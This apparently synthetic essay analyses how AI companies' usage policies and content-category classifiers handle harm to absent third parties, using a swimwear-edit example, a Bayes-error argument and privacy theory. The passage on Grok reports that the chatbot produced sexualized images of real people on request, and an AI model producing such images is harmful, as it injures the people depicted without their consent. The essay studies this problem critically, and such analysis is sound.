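# Content Categories and Harm to Absent Third Parties in AI Usage Policies

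## Content categories, consent and people outside the conversation

Companies that offer AI systems publish rules on how people may use them and run automatic checks for requests and outputs that break those rules. The checks mostly sort material by content category, a class of output defined by what the text or image contains, such as nudity, gore or instructions for making a weapon.

Some harms do not fit these categories. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be an advertisement, a holiday snapshot or a form of abuse, depending on who she is and whether she agreed to the picture. A person-dependent harm exists only because of who is depicted, named or targeted, and whether that person agreed. It often falls on an absent third party, a real person whom an output affects but who is not in the conversation. That person cannot object to the request and usually does not know about it.

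### Usage policies, safety taxonomies and classifiers

A usage policy is a company's published rules on what people may use its AI system for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone who submits input to the company's Claude models, including developers who build products on Claude and their customers. Anthropic may warn users who break the policy, limit their access or close their accounts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, work similarly.

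Both companies already have rules that depend on consent. Anthropic prohibits non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or intimate images of a real person made or shared without that person's agreement, including AI-generated images. OpenAI also prohibits non-consensual intimate content, and it forbids using someone's likeness, such as a photorealistic image or a voice, without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. The written rules therefore cover person-dependent harm, but applying them is harder, and software does much of that work.

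The software is usually a classifier, a model that labels an input or output as allowed or not, often by category. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a typical example, labels a prompt or response "safe" or "unsafe" and, if it is unsafe, adds one of 14 category codes. When a user asks how to make a bomb, it returns S9, the code for indiscriminate weapons.

A safety taxonomy is the list of harm categories that a classifier or benchmark uses. Taxonomies differ in length and wording. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, applies the same 11 categories, including privacy, sexual content and hate speech, to both requests and responses. A classifier cannot give a harm its own label if its taxonomy has no category for that harm.

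Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, audited 17 taxonomies, benchmarks and policies containing 174 categories. They could reliably code 144 of the definitions. Most of these (104) describe the model's output, while 25 describe what the user intends and 15 describe the user's own situation or the effect on the user. Some of the 104 still concern harm to people, such as Llama Guard's defamation category, which covers false statements that injure a living person's reputation. All 14 categories from Anthropic's usage policy fell under intent, which makes sense because a usage policy addresses what people do, while a classifier works only from text or pixels.

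Checks can act on the prompt, the output, or a post after someone has published it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on both prompt and output for its current image generator. A language model first refuses requests that break OpenAI's policies. A second model then examines the text together with any uploaded photograph, and later examines the finished image before the user sees it. According to Meta, filtering the input stops a bad request before the model answers, while filtering the output gives the model a chance to answer a bad request safely and blocks only unsafe answers.

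If the user then posts the result on a social network, that network's own rules apply, and its moderators can remove the post, label it or limit who sees it. They also have more information to work with. A check on the prompt can examine the user's words and the uploaded photograph, and a check on the output can also examine the finished picture. Moderators may also have a caption, comments and complaints from other people, possibly including the person in the picture. This is usually an absent third party's first chance to object, and the image is already in circulation by then.

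### The swimwear edit

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an adult and asks an AI system to edit it so that the person wears swimwear. Here are four versions of the request:

- The photograph shows the user, who wants to see how a swimsuit would look before buying it. The only person affected has asked for the picture.
- The photograph shows a professional model. She has agreed to let a clothing shop produce its catalogue this way, without a new photo session for every garment.
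- The photograph is a colleague's portrait from the staff directory. She does not know about the edit and has not agreed to it.
- The "photograph" shows an invented character whose face the user made earlier with an image generator. Unless the face happens to match a real person's, there is nobody to harm.

The instruction can be the same, word for word, in all four versions, and the finished pictures differ in little more than the face. Yet only the colleague has suffered a person-dependent harm. Someone has made an intimate picture of her that others may take for real, and it harms her even though it shows no more than she might show on a beach. The model's case could also go wrong, if the shop used her picture for something she had not agreed to, and again the pixels would look the same. (If the person were under 18, agreement would not settle the matter. OpenAI prohibits sexualizing children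 whoever consents.)

Google offers a similar shopping tool, Try-On, which puts clothes on a person in an uploaded photograph. Users must upload a picture of themselves or one they have permission to use, and on its help page Google makes them "solely responsible" for having that permission. No one can use the tool to try on bathing suits or lingerie. Google thus handles the swimwear edit through a content category, the type of garment, and relies on the user's word for other clothes. Relying on the user's word may offer little protection. Information Age, an Australian technology news site, reported that testers appeared able to upload pictures of other people, although Google said its policies did not allow it.

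People do make the harmful version of the request. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) confirmed 1,526 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok for a sexualized image of a real person and got one. Of these, 5.2% involved replacing the person's clothes with swimwear, although DW reported that X had announced in January that it had blocked edits putting real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis".

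Text can do the same kind of harm. A named woman's home address is harmless on a party invitation she wrote and useful in a note to a courier, but it could get her killed if someone sent it to a violent former husband she has moved away from. The address contains no slur, threat or sexual word for a filter to find. Both usage policies cover such a message. OpenAI prohibits distributing people's private information without their authorization, and Anthropic prohibits misusing non-public contact details and locating people in order to harass or harm them. Llama Guard also has a privacy category, for sensitive "nonpublic" information that could undermine someone's security. But the text alone doesn't show whether the address is public or whether the woman minds the recipient having it.

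### How a rule can miss the harm

Sometimes no category covers the harm. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes a Facebook case in which someone used AI to alter a news interview with a young woman who volunteered for a group that campaigns on women's health education. In the altered video, she claims to hold an official health post and gives advice about eating while consuming junk food. She had said none of this. Meta left the video up. Its bullying rules covered insults about appearance and some unwanted manipulated images, but not the fabrication of what a person did. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, overturned the decision in September 2026. The harm lay entirely in attributing invented conduct to a real woman, as the video contained no nudity or gore.

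A company's usage policy can also forbid content that its classifier has no label for. OpenAI gives developers a free moderation tool with 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. None covers privacy, likeness or NCII. The tool may flag an explicit fake of a real woman as sexual, but it would flag a consensual picture for the same reason. The harassment category works only on text, so an image sent without text scores zero for harassment, whoever is in it.

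OpenAI's own image generator may still block such pictures, because it relies on the separate checks described in the OpenAI system card. Those checks cover real people, but the published test results give little indication of how well. "Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" fall under "Other", together with religious satire and attempts to get round the safeguards, and there is a single set of results for the whole group.

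In other cases a category covers the harm, but the content does not show the deciding fact. A rule against non-consensual images applies to the colleague's picture, for example, but nobody can tell from the image that she did not consent. Fontana and colleagues had the text of the conversations and, in most cases, the images, and still could not establish whether the person depicted had agreed. They relied instead on how users phrased their requests. Users presented themselves as the person in the picture in 57 conversations and referred to someone else in 1,469. The researchers concluded that the great majority were probably non-consensual, but they warn that the wording does not prove this in any single case. A user can ask on behalf of a friend who has agreed, or pretend to be the person in the photograph. The annotators sometimes could not even tell whether an image showed a real person.

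Defamation is also hard to identify from the text alone, because a false accusation against a named person can read exactly like a true one. Meta acknowledges that its classifier may need up-to-date factual knowledge to judge such statements fully.

A company can close a gap in its taxonomy by writing a new category. But if the decision depends on a fact that the content does not show, a new category will not help. The company then needs other evidence, such as the user's answer to a question, a report from the person depicted or a record of permission.

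A rule can also lead to the wrong remedy. Many content categories exist to protect the people who see the material, and an age limit or a warning screen can be enough to do that. Neither helps the colleague, whose other colleagues are all adults. Meta chose an age limit for an apparently AI-generated video of a woman with her underwear briefly visible. The video stayed on Instagram for adults only, until the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* required its removal. The case is an imperfect example because Meta also said it had no sign that the woman was a real person. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* blamed the choice of rule, arguing that Meta had treated a report of impersonation as a question of adult nudity. That choice led naturally to an age limit.

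Egal and Taskin describe a different mismatch, in which the victim is the user and not an absent third party. A child tells a chatbot that an adult is hurting her. None of the taxonomies they audited has a category for this. They point out that adding one would not be enough, because the classifiers' flags are meant to block, filter or refuse, and suppressing the child's message would leave her worse off.

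### Blocking material that harms no absent person

Sorting by content also produces the opposite error. A love story with an explicit scene between two invented adults involves no real person, so nobody's consent is missing. Yet Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content in general, including depictions of sex acts and erotic chats, whether or not a real person is involved. Meta defines Llama Guard's sexual content category as responses that contain erotica, so the category covers the love story but not a message with a stranger's address in it.

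A company may have other reasons for such a ban. Some of its users are children, its business customers may not want erotica in their products, and laws on explicit material vary from country to country. Whether those reasons are good enough is a separate question. But the ban is a poor way to protect absent third parties, because it blocks the love story and would allow the colleague's swimwear picture as long as the picture was not explicit. Extending the ban to swimwear would block her picture, but it would also block the requests from the shopper, the model and the writer with the invented character.

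## Theory: what a label based on content alone cannot show

A short formal argument generalizes the swimwear example. Let *x* be the content, meaning everything a classifier receives, such as the text of a request and the uploaded photograph. Let *z* be the facts that the content does not settle about who the person is and what, if anything, she agreed to. Harm depends on both, so let *h*(*x*, *z*) equal 1 if the output harms someone and 0 if it does not.

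Now take all the requests that share the same content. Some are harmful and some are not, because *z* differs, but a classifier that receives only *x* has to treat them alike. If it allows them, it makes a mistake on every harmful one. If it blocks them, it makes a mistake on every harmless one. The best it can do is make the rarer mistake, so

P(error | *x*) ≥ min( P(*h* = 1 | *x*), P(*h* = 0 | *x*) ).

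Deciding at random does not help, because the error rate then falls between the two. The average of the right-hand side over all content, weighted by how often each *x* occurs, is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach from content alone. Statisticians call this the Bayes error, and *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes it as the "minimal inevitable error of any classifier". A larger model or more training data can bring a classifier closer to this limit but not below it. *Big Data Classification Using Augmented Decision Trees* (2017) concludes that where even the best possible classifier does badly, higher accuracy requires more informative inputs.

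The limit is close to zero for content that is nearly always harmful or nearly always harmless, and it is highest, at one half, when harm is as likely as not. The argument applies to any group of inputs whose differences carry no information about harm, so the inputs need not be identical. For example, a classifier might recognize a famous actress by her face, but that would not show whether she agreed to the picture.

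### A thousand swimwear edits

Suppose an AI system receives 1,000 requests to put the adult in a photograph into swimwear, and nothing in the content separates the harmful requests from the rest. The proportions here are pure invention:

| Who is in the photograph | Requests | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Another real person | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| An invented character | 150 | 0 | 150 |

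A classifier that allows all 1,000 edits misses the 300 harmful ones, while one that blocks them all stops 700 harmless ones. The lowest possible error from content alone is therefore 30%.

If the classifier's input also includes whose photograph it is, it can allow every request in the first and third rows without a mistake. It should block every request in the second row, since three quarters of those edits are harmful, but this wrongly stops the 100 edits to which the person had agreed. The error falls from 30% to 10%. The classifier's recall, the share of harmful items that it catches, is 100%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, is 100 out of 700, or about 14%. Avoiding those 100 mistakes would require information about what each person had agreed to.

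An added fact does not always reduce errors. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, 2012), a paper on diagnosing a disease of sheep, proved for a simple two-class case that a new feature never raises the lowest possible error but may leave it unchanged. The error stays the same when the fact shifts the odds without changing the best decision. Say that 100 of the 1,000 requests come from business accounts and that 20 of these are harmful. Harm is then rarer among businesses (20%) than among everyone else (about 31%), but in both groups allowing the edit is still wrong less often than refusing it, so 300 harmful edits still get through.

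The same fact can become useful once the classifier has a second fact. Suppose 80 of the business requests concern another real person, and all 20 harmful ones are among them. A classifier with both facts would allow these 80 and block the remaining 320 requests about other people, of which 280 are harmful and 40 harmless. It would make 60 mistakes instead of 100. Kuncheva and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that nobody can judge a feature's contribution in isolation.

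However, those 60 mistakes include 20 harmful edits that the stricter rule would have caught, so whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing one harmful edit is as bad as wrongly blocking five harmless ones, the best rule is to block whenever the chance of harm exceeds one in six. The company would then make no exception for businesses. If it knew only the content, it would block all 1,000 requests.

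A classifier can also report a probability and leave the decision to a moderator. In the example, it could correctly report a 30% chance of harm for every request, and the moderator would still not know which 300 to stop. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) works through a more extreme case, in which the probability of error is 10% in one context and 90% in another, and both contexts are equally common. Knowing the context cuts the average squared difference between forecast and outcome from 0.25 to 0.09.

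Sometimes the missing fact is in the text around an image. *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online* (2025) identified signs of non-consensual sharing in posts on Reddit, a discussion site. These signs included mentions of hacking or leaks, requests to identify the person shown, and remarks such as "She doesn't know I'm posting this". The researchers then trained a classifier to find similar posts. It can use information that an image filter lacks, but only when people reveal such signs in what they write.

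### Harm and offence

All this assumes that the colleague in the staff photograph is harmed even if she never learns of the picture. *Harm and Self-Interest*, by the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, supports this assumption. Feinberg treats harm as the invasion of an interest, and a person has an interest in something if she stands to gain or lose by how it turns out, regardless of her feelings. He imagines a libel about himself that spreads among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. It harms him although he never hears of it, because his interest in a good reputation is separate from his interest in avoiding hurt feelings.

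A person has to feel something to be offended. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, explains that Feinberg uses "offence" for states such as disgust, shock and embarrassment, which take hold of a person's attention and which nobody can be in without noticing. Feinberg's examples include a bus journey on which other passengers eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. He compares such conduct to a nuisance like a foul smell, which may do no lasting damage but makes it hard to get on with anything else. Feinberg (1985), in *Offense to others*, argues that preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a morally relevant reason for a legal prohibition, although other considerations can outweigh it.

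Content categories overlap a good deal with offence in this sense. Simpson's examples of things that trigger instant aversion include naked bodies, gory images and coarse language, which content rules often cover. Warning screens also fit this account, since Feinberg gives less weight to offence that people can easily avoid. But offence depends on more than content. Simpson compares a woman who meets a flasher with one who sees the same thing because of an accident with an athlete's clothing. Their first reactions may be similar, but the flasher's victim is much more likely to remain troubled.

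Some content categories address harm, so it would go too far to conclude that they mainly track offence. Companies ban instructions for making a weapon because of what people might do with them, even if the instructions disgust no one. A content category suits this harm well because the harm hardly depends on whose name or face appears in the output. The harm from the colleague's picture does depend on who is shown, and the picture might not offend any viewer. The person it harms may never see it.

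A picture that the user makes and never shows to anyone is a harder case, because it cannot damage the colleague's reputation. Feinberg mentions a trespasser who harms a landowner's interest in exclusive possession by taking one unobserved step inside the gates. But he concedes that people may doubt whether such interests are rational. Someone who accepts only the argument from reputation would see no harm until the picture spread, or at least until it was at risk of spreading.

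### Sexual privacy

In *Sexual Privacy* (2019), the law professor Danielle Citron describes an interest that goes beyond reputation. She defines sexual privacy as the social norms that govern access to people's bodies and intimate lives, and to information about them. She argues that people need it to make their own sexual choices and to form close relationships. It also matters for equality, because women and minorities suffer most of the invasions.

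Fake sexual videos are an awkward case for a theory of privacy because they do not show the victim's real body. Citron acknowledges this, but argues that the makers still take control of the victim's sexual identity and present a version of it that she did not choose. On this view, the colleague has a complaint even if every viewer knows the picture is fake. It is less clear whether the view covers a picture that only its maker sees, because Citron objects partly to the makers exhibiting the victim to others.

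One of Citron's cases is Noelle Martin, who was an 18-year-old student in Australia when someone put photographs from her social media profiles into sexual images. The images appeared beside her name and home address. When Martin asked one site to remove a fake video, its operator demanded nude photographs in return. Citron adds that employers often reject applicants because of what a search for their name brings up. A victim could therefore miss out on a job without learning why, which is the kind of unnoticed harm Feinberg had in mind.

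Citron also says that consent "does not operate like an on-off switch". A tenant who lets a handyman in to fix a leak has not agreed to a hidden camera in her bathroom. So in the formal argument, *z* has to include what the person agreed to, for what purpose and for which audience; the professional model, for example, agreed only to appear in a catalogue.

Some feminist scholars objected to an earlier proposal by Citron and Mary Anne Franks to criminalize posting nude images without consent. They thought it implied that women should be ashamed of their bodies. Citron replies that the law would protect each person's decision about who sees her naked. The objection seems stronger against a general ban on nudity, which applies whatever the person in the picture decided.

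### Contextual integrity

One way to describe the limits of such an agreement is contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Even a critique, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, calls it perhaps the dominant theory among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. According to Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, a flow of personal information respects privacy if it fits the legitimate norms of its social setting, as when a patient describes symptoms to a doctor. Privacy therefore does not require secrecy. The norms have five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information passes. Those terms can include consent, confidentiality or a legal duty to disclose.

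Suppose the colleague posts a holiday snapshot on her social media profile, and the user copies it into an image editor:

| Parameter | The colleague's post | The user's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The colleague | The user |
| Recipient | Her friends and followers | The AI company, then anyone to whom the user sends the result |
| Subject | The colleague | The colleague |
| Type of information | How she looked on holiday | The snapshot, then an invented view of her body |
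| Terms | She chose to let people look at it | She neither knows nor agrees |

Only the subject stays the same. A woman who lets people look at a photograph has not agreed to let them undress her in it, even though the user might argue that the snapshot was already public. Nissenbaum rejects a similar defence of video cameras in public places. Passers-by could always see one another, but people on camera cannot see who is watching them, which changes the terms on which they are seen. Citron reports that one man made a fake sex video of a girl from his high school using about 380 photographs from her Instagram and Facebook accounts. Even if he was free to look at every photograph, that would not have given him permission to make the video.

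Nissenbaum treats a breach of existing norms as only a presumption against a practice. She then weighs the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. A caricature of a minister made from a campaign photograph might well pass that test.

The theory concerns flows of information, so it fits the copying of the snapshot better than the swimwear picture, which is invented. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded that a sixth parameter, for how the recipient uses the information, may be necessary. This parameter would distinguish looking at a photograph from altering it.

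Of the five parameters, content reliably shows only the type of information. It may also identify the subject if she is famous, but it usually does not show the terms on which the information was shared. Nissenbaum criticizes accounts that make privacy depend on a single factor, such as whether information is sensitive, and cites surveys in which people's expectations varied with all five parameters. She allows simpler rules where the setting determines the other parameters. For example, if a shopping tool could ensure that users uploaded only pictures of themselves, a rule about garments might be enough.

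### The case for content categories

General-purpose systems rarely have such a controlled setting, and content categories have advantages there. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that they make it possible to screen uploads quickly, although it also criticizes classifiers for judging images apart from their context. Content categories also take little effort to apply, because nobody has to contact the person in the picture.

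A category can also be specific enough for outsiders to check. The nudity definition in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) lists visible body parts and settles borderline cases such as sheer clothing, body paint and emojis placed over the skin. An auditor needs only the picture to see whether a moderator followed the definition. Facts about people are often harder to agree on. When two annotators working with Fontana and colleagues judged whether the people in Grok's images were celebrities, private individuals or people with some other public role, their agreement was 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement was 0.91 on whether a person looked feminine, masculine or androgynous. Moderators who agree can still be wrong, since two of them could make the same decisions on all 1,000 swimwear edits and be wrong about 300.

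Content categories also need no identity data. A company that wants to know whose photograph it has received must either ask or check. If it asks, people can lie. If 100 of the 300 users with harmful requests falsely claim to be the person in the photograph, the lowest possible error is 20% instead of 10%. If 200 of them lie, it is 30%, the same as without asking. Checking would be more reliable, but it might mean matching faces against a database that includes people who have never used the system. In Nissenbaum's terms, that is a new flow of information about absent third parties, and it would need its own justification.

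A blunt ban on nudity avoids these problems and stops nude fakes of real people along with all other nudity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 requests to undress the person in a photograph are harmful. Blocking all 1,000 produces 100 mistakes, and no classifier working from the same content could make fewer. A company that thinks a missed fake is much worse than a blocked consensual picture may reasonably want the ban even if most requests are harmless. If it considers a missed fake five times as bad, the ban is the better choice when more than one request in six is harmful.

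This is a good answer to the formal argument where the content makes harm likely, or where one kind of mistake matters far more than the other, but it does not remove the error bound. The ban still blocks the 100 harmless edits and allows the 300 harmful swimwear edits. Even a perfect nudity filter would make both mistakes, because the harmless edits do contain nudity and the swimwear edits do not.

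## Policy documents: what AI companies prohibit

A written rule can depend on facts that no classifier receives, such as whether the person in a photograph has agreed to have it edited. So the complaint that AI companies sort outputs by content may apply to their filters but not to their written rules.

Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. OpenAI's followed eight days later. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) dates from August and covers the chatbot Grok; earlier versions call the company xAI. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to the Google products that refer to it. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* covers only the Llama 3 language models, and the Meta AI assistant has separate terms. Luma AI's *Content Policy* (2026) comes from Luma AI Ltd., which runs a platform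 for generating images and videos. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* cover another image generator.

### What triggers each clause

A clause can apply because of what the output contains, whether someone has consented, what the user intends or may cause, or whether the output deceives people. Anthropic's ban on erotic chats, for example, depends only on content. The table sorts the clauses that matter most to absent third parties, except the rules on children.

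| Company | Content | Missing consent | Purpose or likely effect | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No general ban on explicit material | Intimate content; private or sensitive information | Harassment, intimidation | Impersonation; likenesses that could confuse people, if also without consent |
| Anthropic | Sex acts, fetish material, erotic chats | Intimate imagery; tracking; sharing personal information | Humiliation; dossiers meant to harass or harm | Impersonation, except clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction |
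| SpaceXSI | Pornographic likenesses; real people in an intimate or sexual context | No express clause | Stalking, doxing | Deceptive impersonation; false light |
| Google | Sexually explicit material | Intimate imagery; tracking; personal data where the law requires consent | Harassment, bullying, insults | Undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive |
| Meta | No general ban on explicit material | Private information where the law requires consent | Harassment, bullying | Impersonation without consent or legal right; defamation |
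| Luma AI | Graphic violence; no general ban on explicit material | Sexualized depictions; realistic likenesses; uploaded photographs | Humiliation, stalking | Misrepresenting what someone said or did |
| Midjourney | Nudity, sexualized imagery, gore | No clause for people depicted | Images of real people that could cause harm | Images meant to deceive |

Only SpaceXSI and Midjourney have no clause that expressly depends on the consent of the person affected, and both have special rules for pictures of real people. SpaceXSI's ban on putting real people in a sexual context is in the content column because it applies whether or not those people consented.

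The companies also disagree about whether to prohibit explicit material in itself. Anthropic prohibits the love story with two invented adults, but OpenAI's and Luma AI's policies do not. OpenAI does prohibit exposing minors to sexual content, so a user could not send the story to a minor.

### Four requests about one colleague

Suppose a user makes four requests about the colleague in the staff photograph, who knows about none of them:

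- The swimwear edit.
- A realistic picture of her at a protest she never attended, clearly labelled as AI-generated.
- An obviously fake picture of her eating from a pig trough, which the user plans to send round the office.
- A file with her home address, daily routine and relatives, compiled from public web pages. The user gives no reason for wanting it.

On a plain reading, the policies give these answers:

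| Company | Swimwear edit | Labelled fake | Humiliating picture | Dossier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prohibited if it is intimate or could pass as real | No clear rule | Prohibited if it counts as harassment | Prohibited if the information is private or sensitive |
| Anthropic | Depends on the meaning of "intimate" | No clear rule | Prohibited | Depends mainly on purpose |
| SpaceXSI | Prohibited | No clear rule | Only a general ban on abuse | Prohibited if it amounts to stalking, doxing or a breach of privacy |
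| Google | Depends on the meaning of "intimate" | No clear rule | Prohibited | Prohibited if it counts as monitoring or the law requires consent |
| Meta | No specific rule | No clear rule | Prohibited if it counts as harassment or bullying | Depends on the law |
| Luma AI | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not relevant to an image and video service |

#### The swimwear edit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but their policies do not define "intimate", and readers could reasonably disagree about whether a picture of someone in a bikini counts. OpenAI's likeness rule avoids this problem because it covers any use of a person's likeness without consent that "could confuse authenticity", as a convincing edit of a staff portrait could. Anthropic's ban on misleading information about a person might also apply if the user passed the edited picture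 off as real.

SpaceXSI prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons" and other alterations that put a real person in an intimate or sexual context. The clause fairly clearly covers the colleague, but it makes no exception for consent, so it also seems to cover the shopper who wants to see herself in a swimsuit and the professional model.

The clause can be read more narrowly, because SpaceXSI gives it as an example of violating someone's privacy or right of publicity, and a woman who edits her own photograph violates nobody's rights. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) supports that reading, since it defines the prohibited images as ones made or shared without the person's consent.

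The broad reading is easier to apply because a moderator only has to establish that the person is real. In the invented example of 1,000 swimwear requests, it would block all 300 harmful edits, but also 550 harmless ones, 450 by users editing themselves and 100 of people who had agreed. This is better than allowing every request only if allowing a harmful edit is at least 1.8 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

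Luma AI relies much more heavily on consent. Users may upload only pictures of themselves or of people who have explicitly agreed to the use of their likeness on the platform. Uploading the colleague's picture therefore breaks the rules regardless of what she is wearing. Even the professional model's agreement with the shop might not be enough, unless it covered this platform. Luma AI applies the same rule to features that animate a photograph so that people hug or kiss. The colleague might well object to a video of herself hugging a man who has been pestering her, even though a video of two people hugging is usually harmless.

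Meta's Llama 3 policy has no clause on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), possibly because it covers language models, although it does mention defamatory images. The policy would prohibit NCII only if it broke one of Meta's broader rules, for example by forming part of a harassment campaign.

#### The labelled fake

Clearly labeled content avoids breaking most rules against deception. OpenAI prohibits using a person's likeness without consent only where it "could" cause confusion. A label removes the confusion, but someone might crop it off later, so the rule could arguably still apply. Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its impersonation ban, and Google prohibits impersonation only "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". SpaceXSI prohibits showing someone in a "false light", a term from American privacy law for publicity that gives a misleading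 impression of a person. A label also weakens that complaint.

Under these rules the colleague probably has no complaint about the protest picture, even if it causes trouble with her employer. She does have one under Luma AI's policy, which prohibits realistic likenesses made without consent, "particularly" those designed to deceive or harm. "Particularly" suggests that deception makes the offence worse but isn't required.

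Google describes its rules more broadly on its help pages. One about enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, gives "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of a privacy violation and does not mention disclosure. Another invites people to report images and videos from the Gemini app that show their likeness without their explicit consent, but says only that such material "may" break the policy. A user who read just the policy would not learn that a labelled picture could break Google's rules.

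The answers would change if the labelled fake were sexual, because the clauses on non-consensual intimate imagery in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's policies contain no exception for labelled images. This fits Citron's account of sexual privacy.

Taken literally, Luma AI's stricter rule requires a minister's permission even for a caricature based on a campaign photograph. A narrower clause in the same policy bars uploads of celebrities, public figures and private individuals without permission if the result could pass for a real event or show them in a false or harmful light. That clause would be unnecessary if every upload already required consent, so it is unclear which rule Luma AI would apply to the caricature.

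#### The humiliating picture

Anthropic's ban on using its products to shame or humiliate individuals covers the pig-trough picture most directly. Luma AI prohibits content intended to humiliate a person, and Google even prohibits "the insulting of others". These rules apply even if the picture is neither sexual nor deceptive. They also don't mention consent, although a colleague who had asked for the picture as a joke would be unlikely to feel humiliated by it.

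OpenAI and Meta prohibit harassment, and Meta also prohibits bullying. A single picture might not count as either, especially if the user had never bothered the colleague before. OpenAI's rule against shaming people for their bodies or appearance covers only minors. SpaceXSI has no specific rule against harassing or humiliating an adult, so it would have to rely on its general bans on abusive activity and harming people.

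Midjourney's rule covers images of real people that "could be used to harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm". It is easier to apply because a moderator does not have to establish what the user intended. But almost any recognizable picture could be used to harm somebody, so much depends on the moderator's judgment.

#### The dossier

OpenAI prohibits aggregating or profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorization, whatever the purpose. The rule's wording does not settle whether this covers information already on public web pages, such as an address. Under Nissenbaum's theory, compiling such information may still violate privacy, because each page may have fitted the norms of its own setting, but a single file on one woman's home and movements passes that information on under different terms.

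Purpose matters more in Anthropic's policy. It prohibits compiling a dossier to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the person. It also prohibits building profiles for sale or disclosure without people's agreement, but only when this serves another prohibited use. These two clauses might not cover the user who gives no reason. A third clause still could, because it prohibits tracking a person without consent, including by analysing data that someone has already collected.

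The purpose condition protects people who have good reasons to compile files on others without asking them, such as a creditor tracing a debtor. Anthropic also exempts journalism from its surveillance rules unless it serves a prohibited purpose. But a stalker's dossier may be identical to a reporter's, so a classifier given only the text could not tell them apart, as with the swimwear edit.

Google and Meta both prohibit certain uses of personal information without legally required consent, so the same use could violate their policies in one country but not in another.

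### When the person-based clauses arrived

OpenAI's changelog goes back to early 2021, when the company called its rules "use case guidelines" and they covered what developers could build. OpenAI added a section of content guidelines in November 2021, moved to what it called an outcomes-based approach in October 2022, and combined its use-case and content policies into one set of rules in February 2023.

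The changelog does not record when OpenAI first wrote rules about consent. The text that took effect on October 29, 2025 banned non-consensual intimate content, and *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists the ban among that version's additional prohibitions. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions no change to the rules on intimate content or likeness, so both sets of rules probably predate that update.

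Anthropic's history fits the complaint about content better, at least on the surface. The company's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had seven headings for prohibited uses, each naming a kind of "content", from "abusive or fraudulent content" to "violent, hateful, or threatening content". But some clauses under those headings were already about people. Anthropic prohibited tracking someone without consent, which it listed under deceptive content, and it prohibited humiliating individuals.

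In June 2024 Anthropic replaced most of these headings with descriptions of conduct, such as "Do Not Compromise Someone's Privacy or Identity". Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) explains that the company also merged its general rules with those for businesses, to make clear that some rules apply to everyone. The 2024 text mentioned sharing personal information without consent but had no NCII clause. Anthropic added that clause between then and the current version. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) does not mention the addition, but it covers only "some of the changes".

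Later versions sometimes gave consent a smaller role. In 2024 Anthropic prohibited impersonating real entities to mislead others "without consent or legal right". The current clause drops those words and has an exception for parody, satire and fiction that are disclosed to the audience. By contrast, Anthropic used to ban scoring people for trustworthiness outright, and now bans it only if those people have not been notified or have not consented.

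The change at xAI was more abrupt. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", which would not cover a woman in a bikini. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the company introduced a technical block on edits putting real people in bikinis in January 2026. A written ban on undressing real people was in place by July 12, when ConductAtlas captured it for *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026).

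An older policy without an NCII clause did not necessarily permit NCII. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google said that its revision made the ban explicit but introduced no new policies. Anthropic could likewise have acted against such images in 2024 under its rules on humiliation or privacy.

A clause can also move from one document to another. Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* reported in 2026 that Meta had removed six prohibitions from its global terms for Meta AI. The prohibitions, which followed the wording of the European Union's AI Act, covered practices such as collecting facial images in bulk for recognition databases and inferring people's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. The newsletter's next issue, *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*, reported that Meta had added six prohibitions from the Act to its global acceptable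 use policy. Someone who checked only the terms would have concluded that Meta had dropped the rules.

### Are the written rules organized by content?

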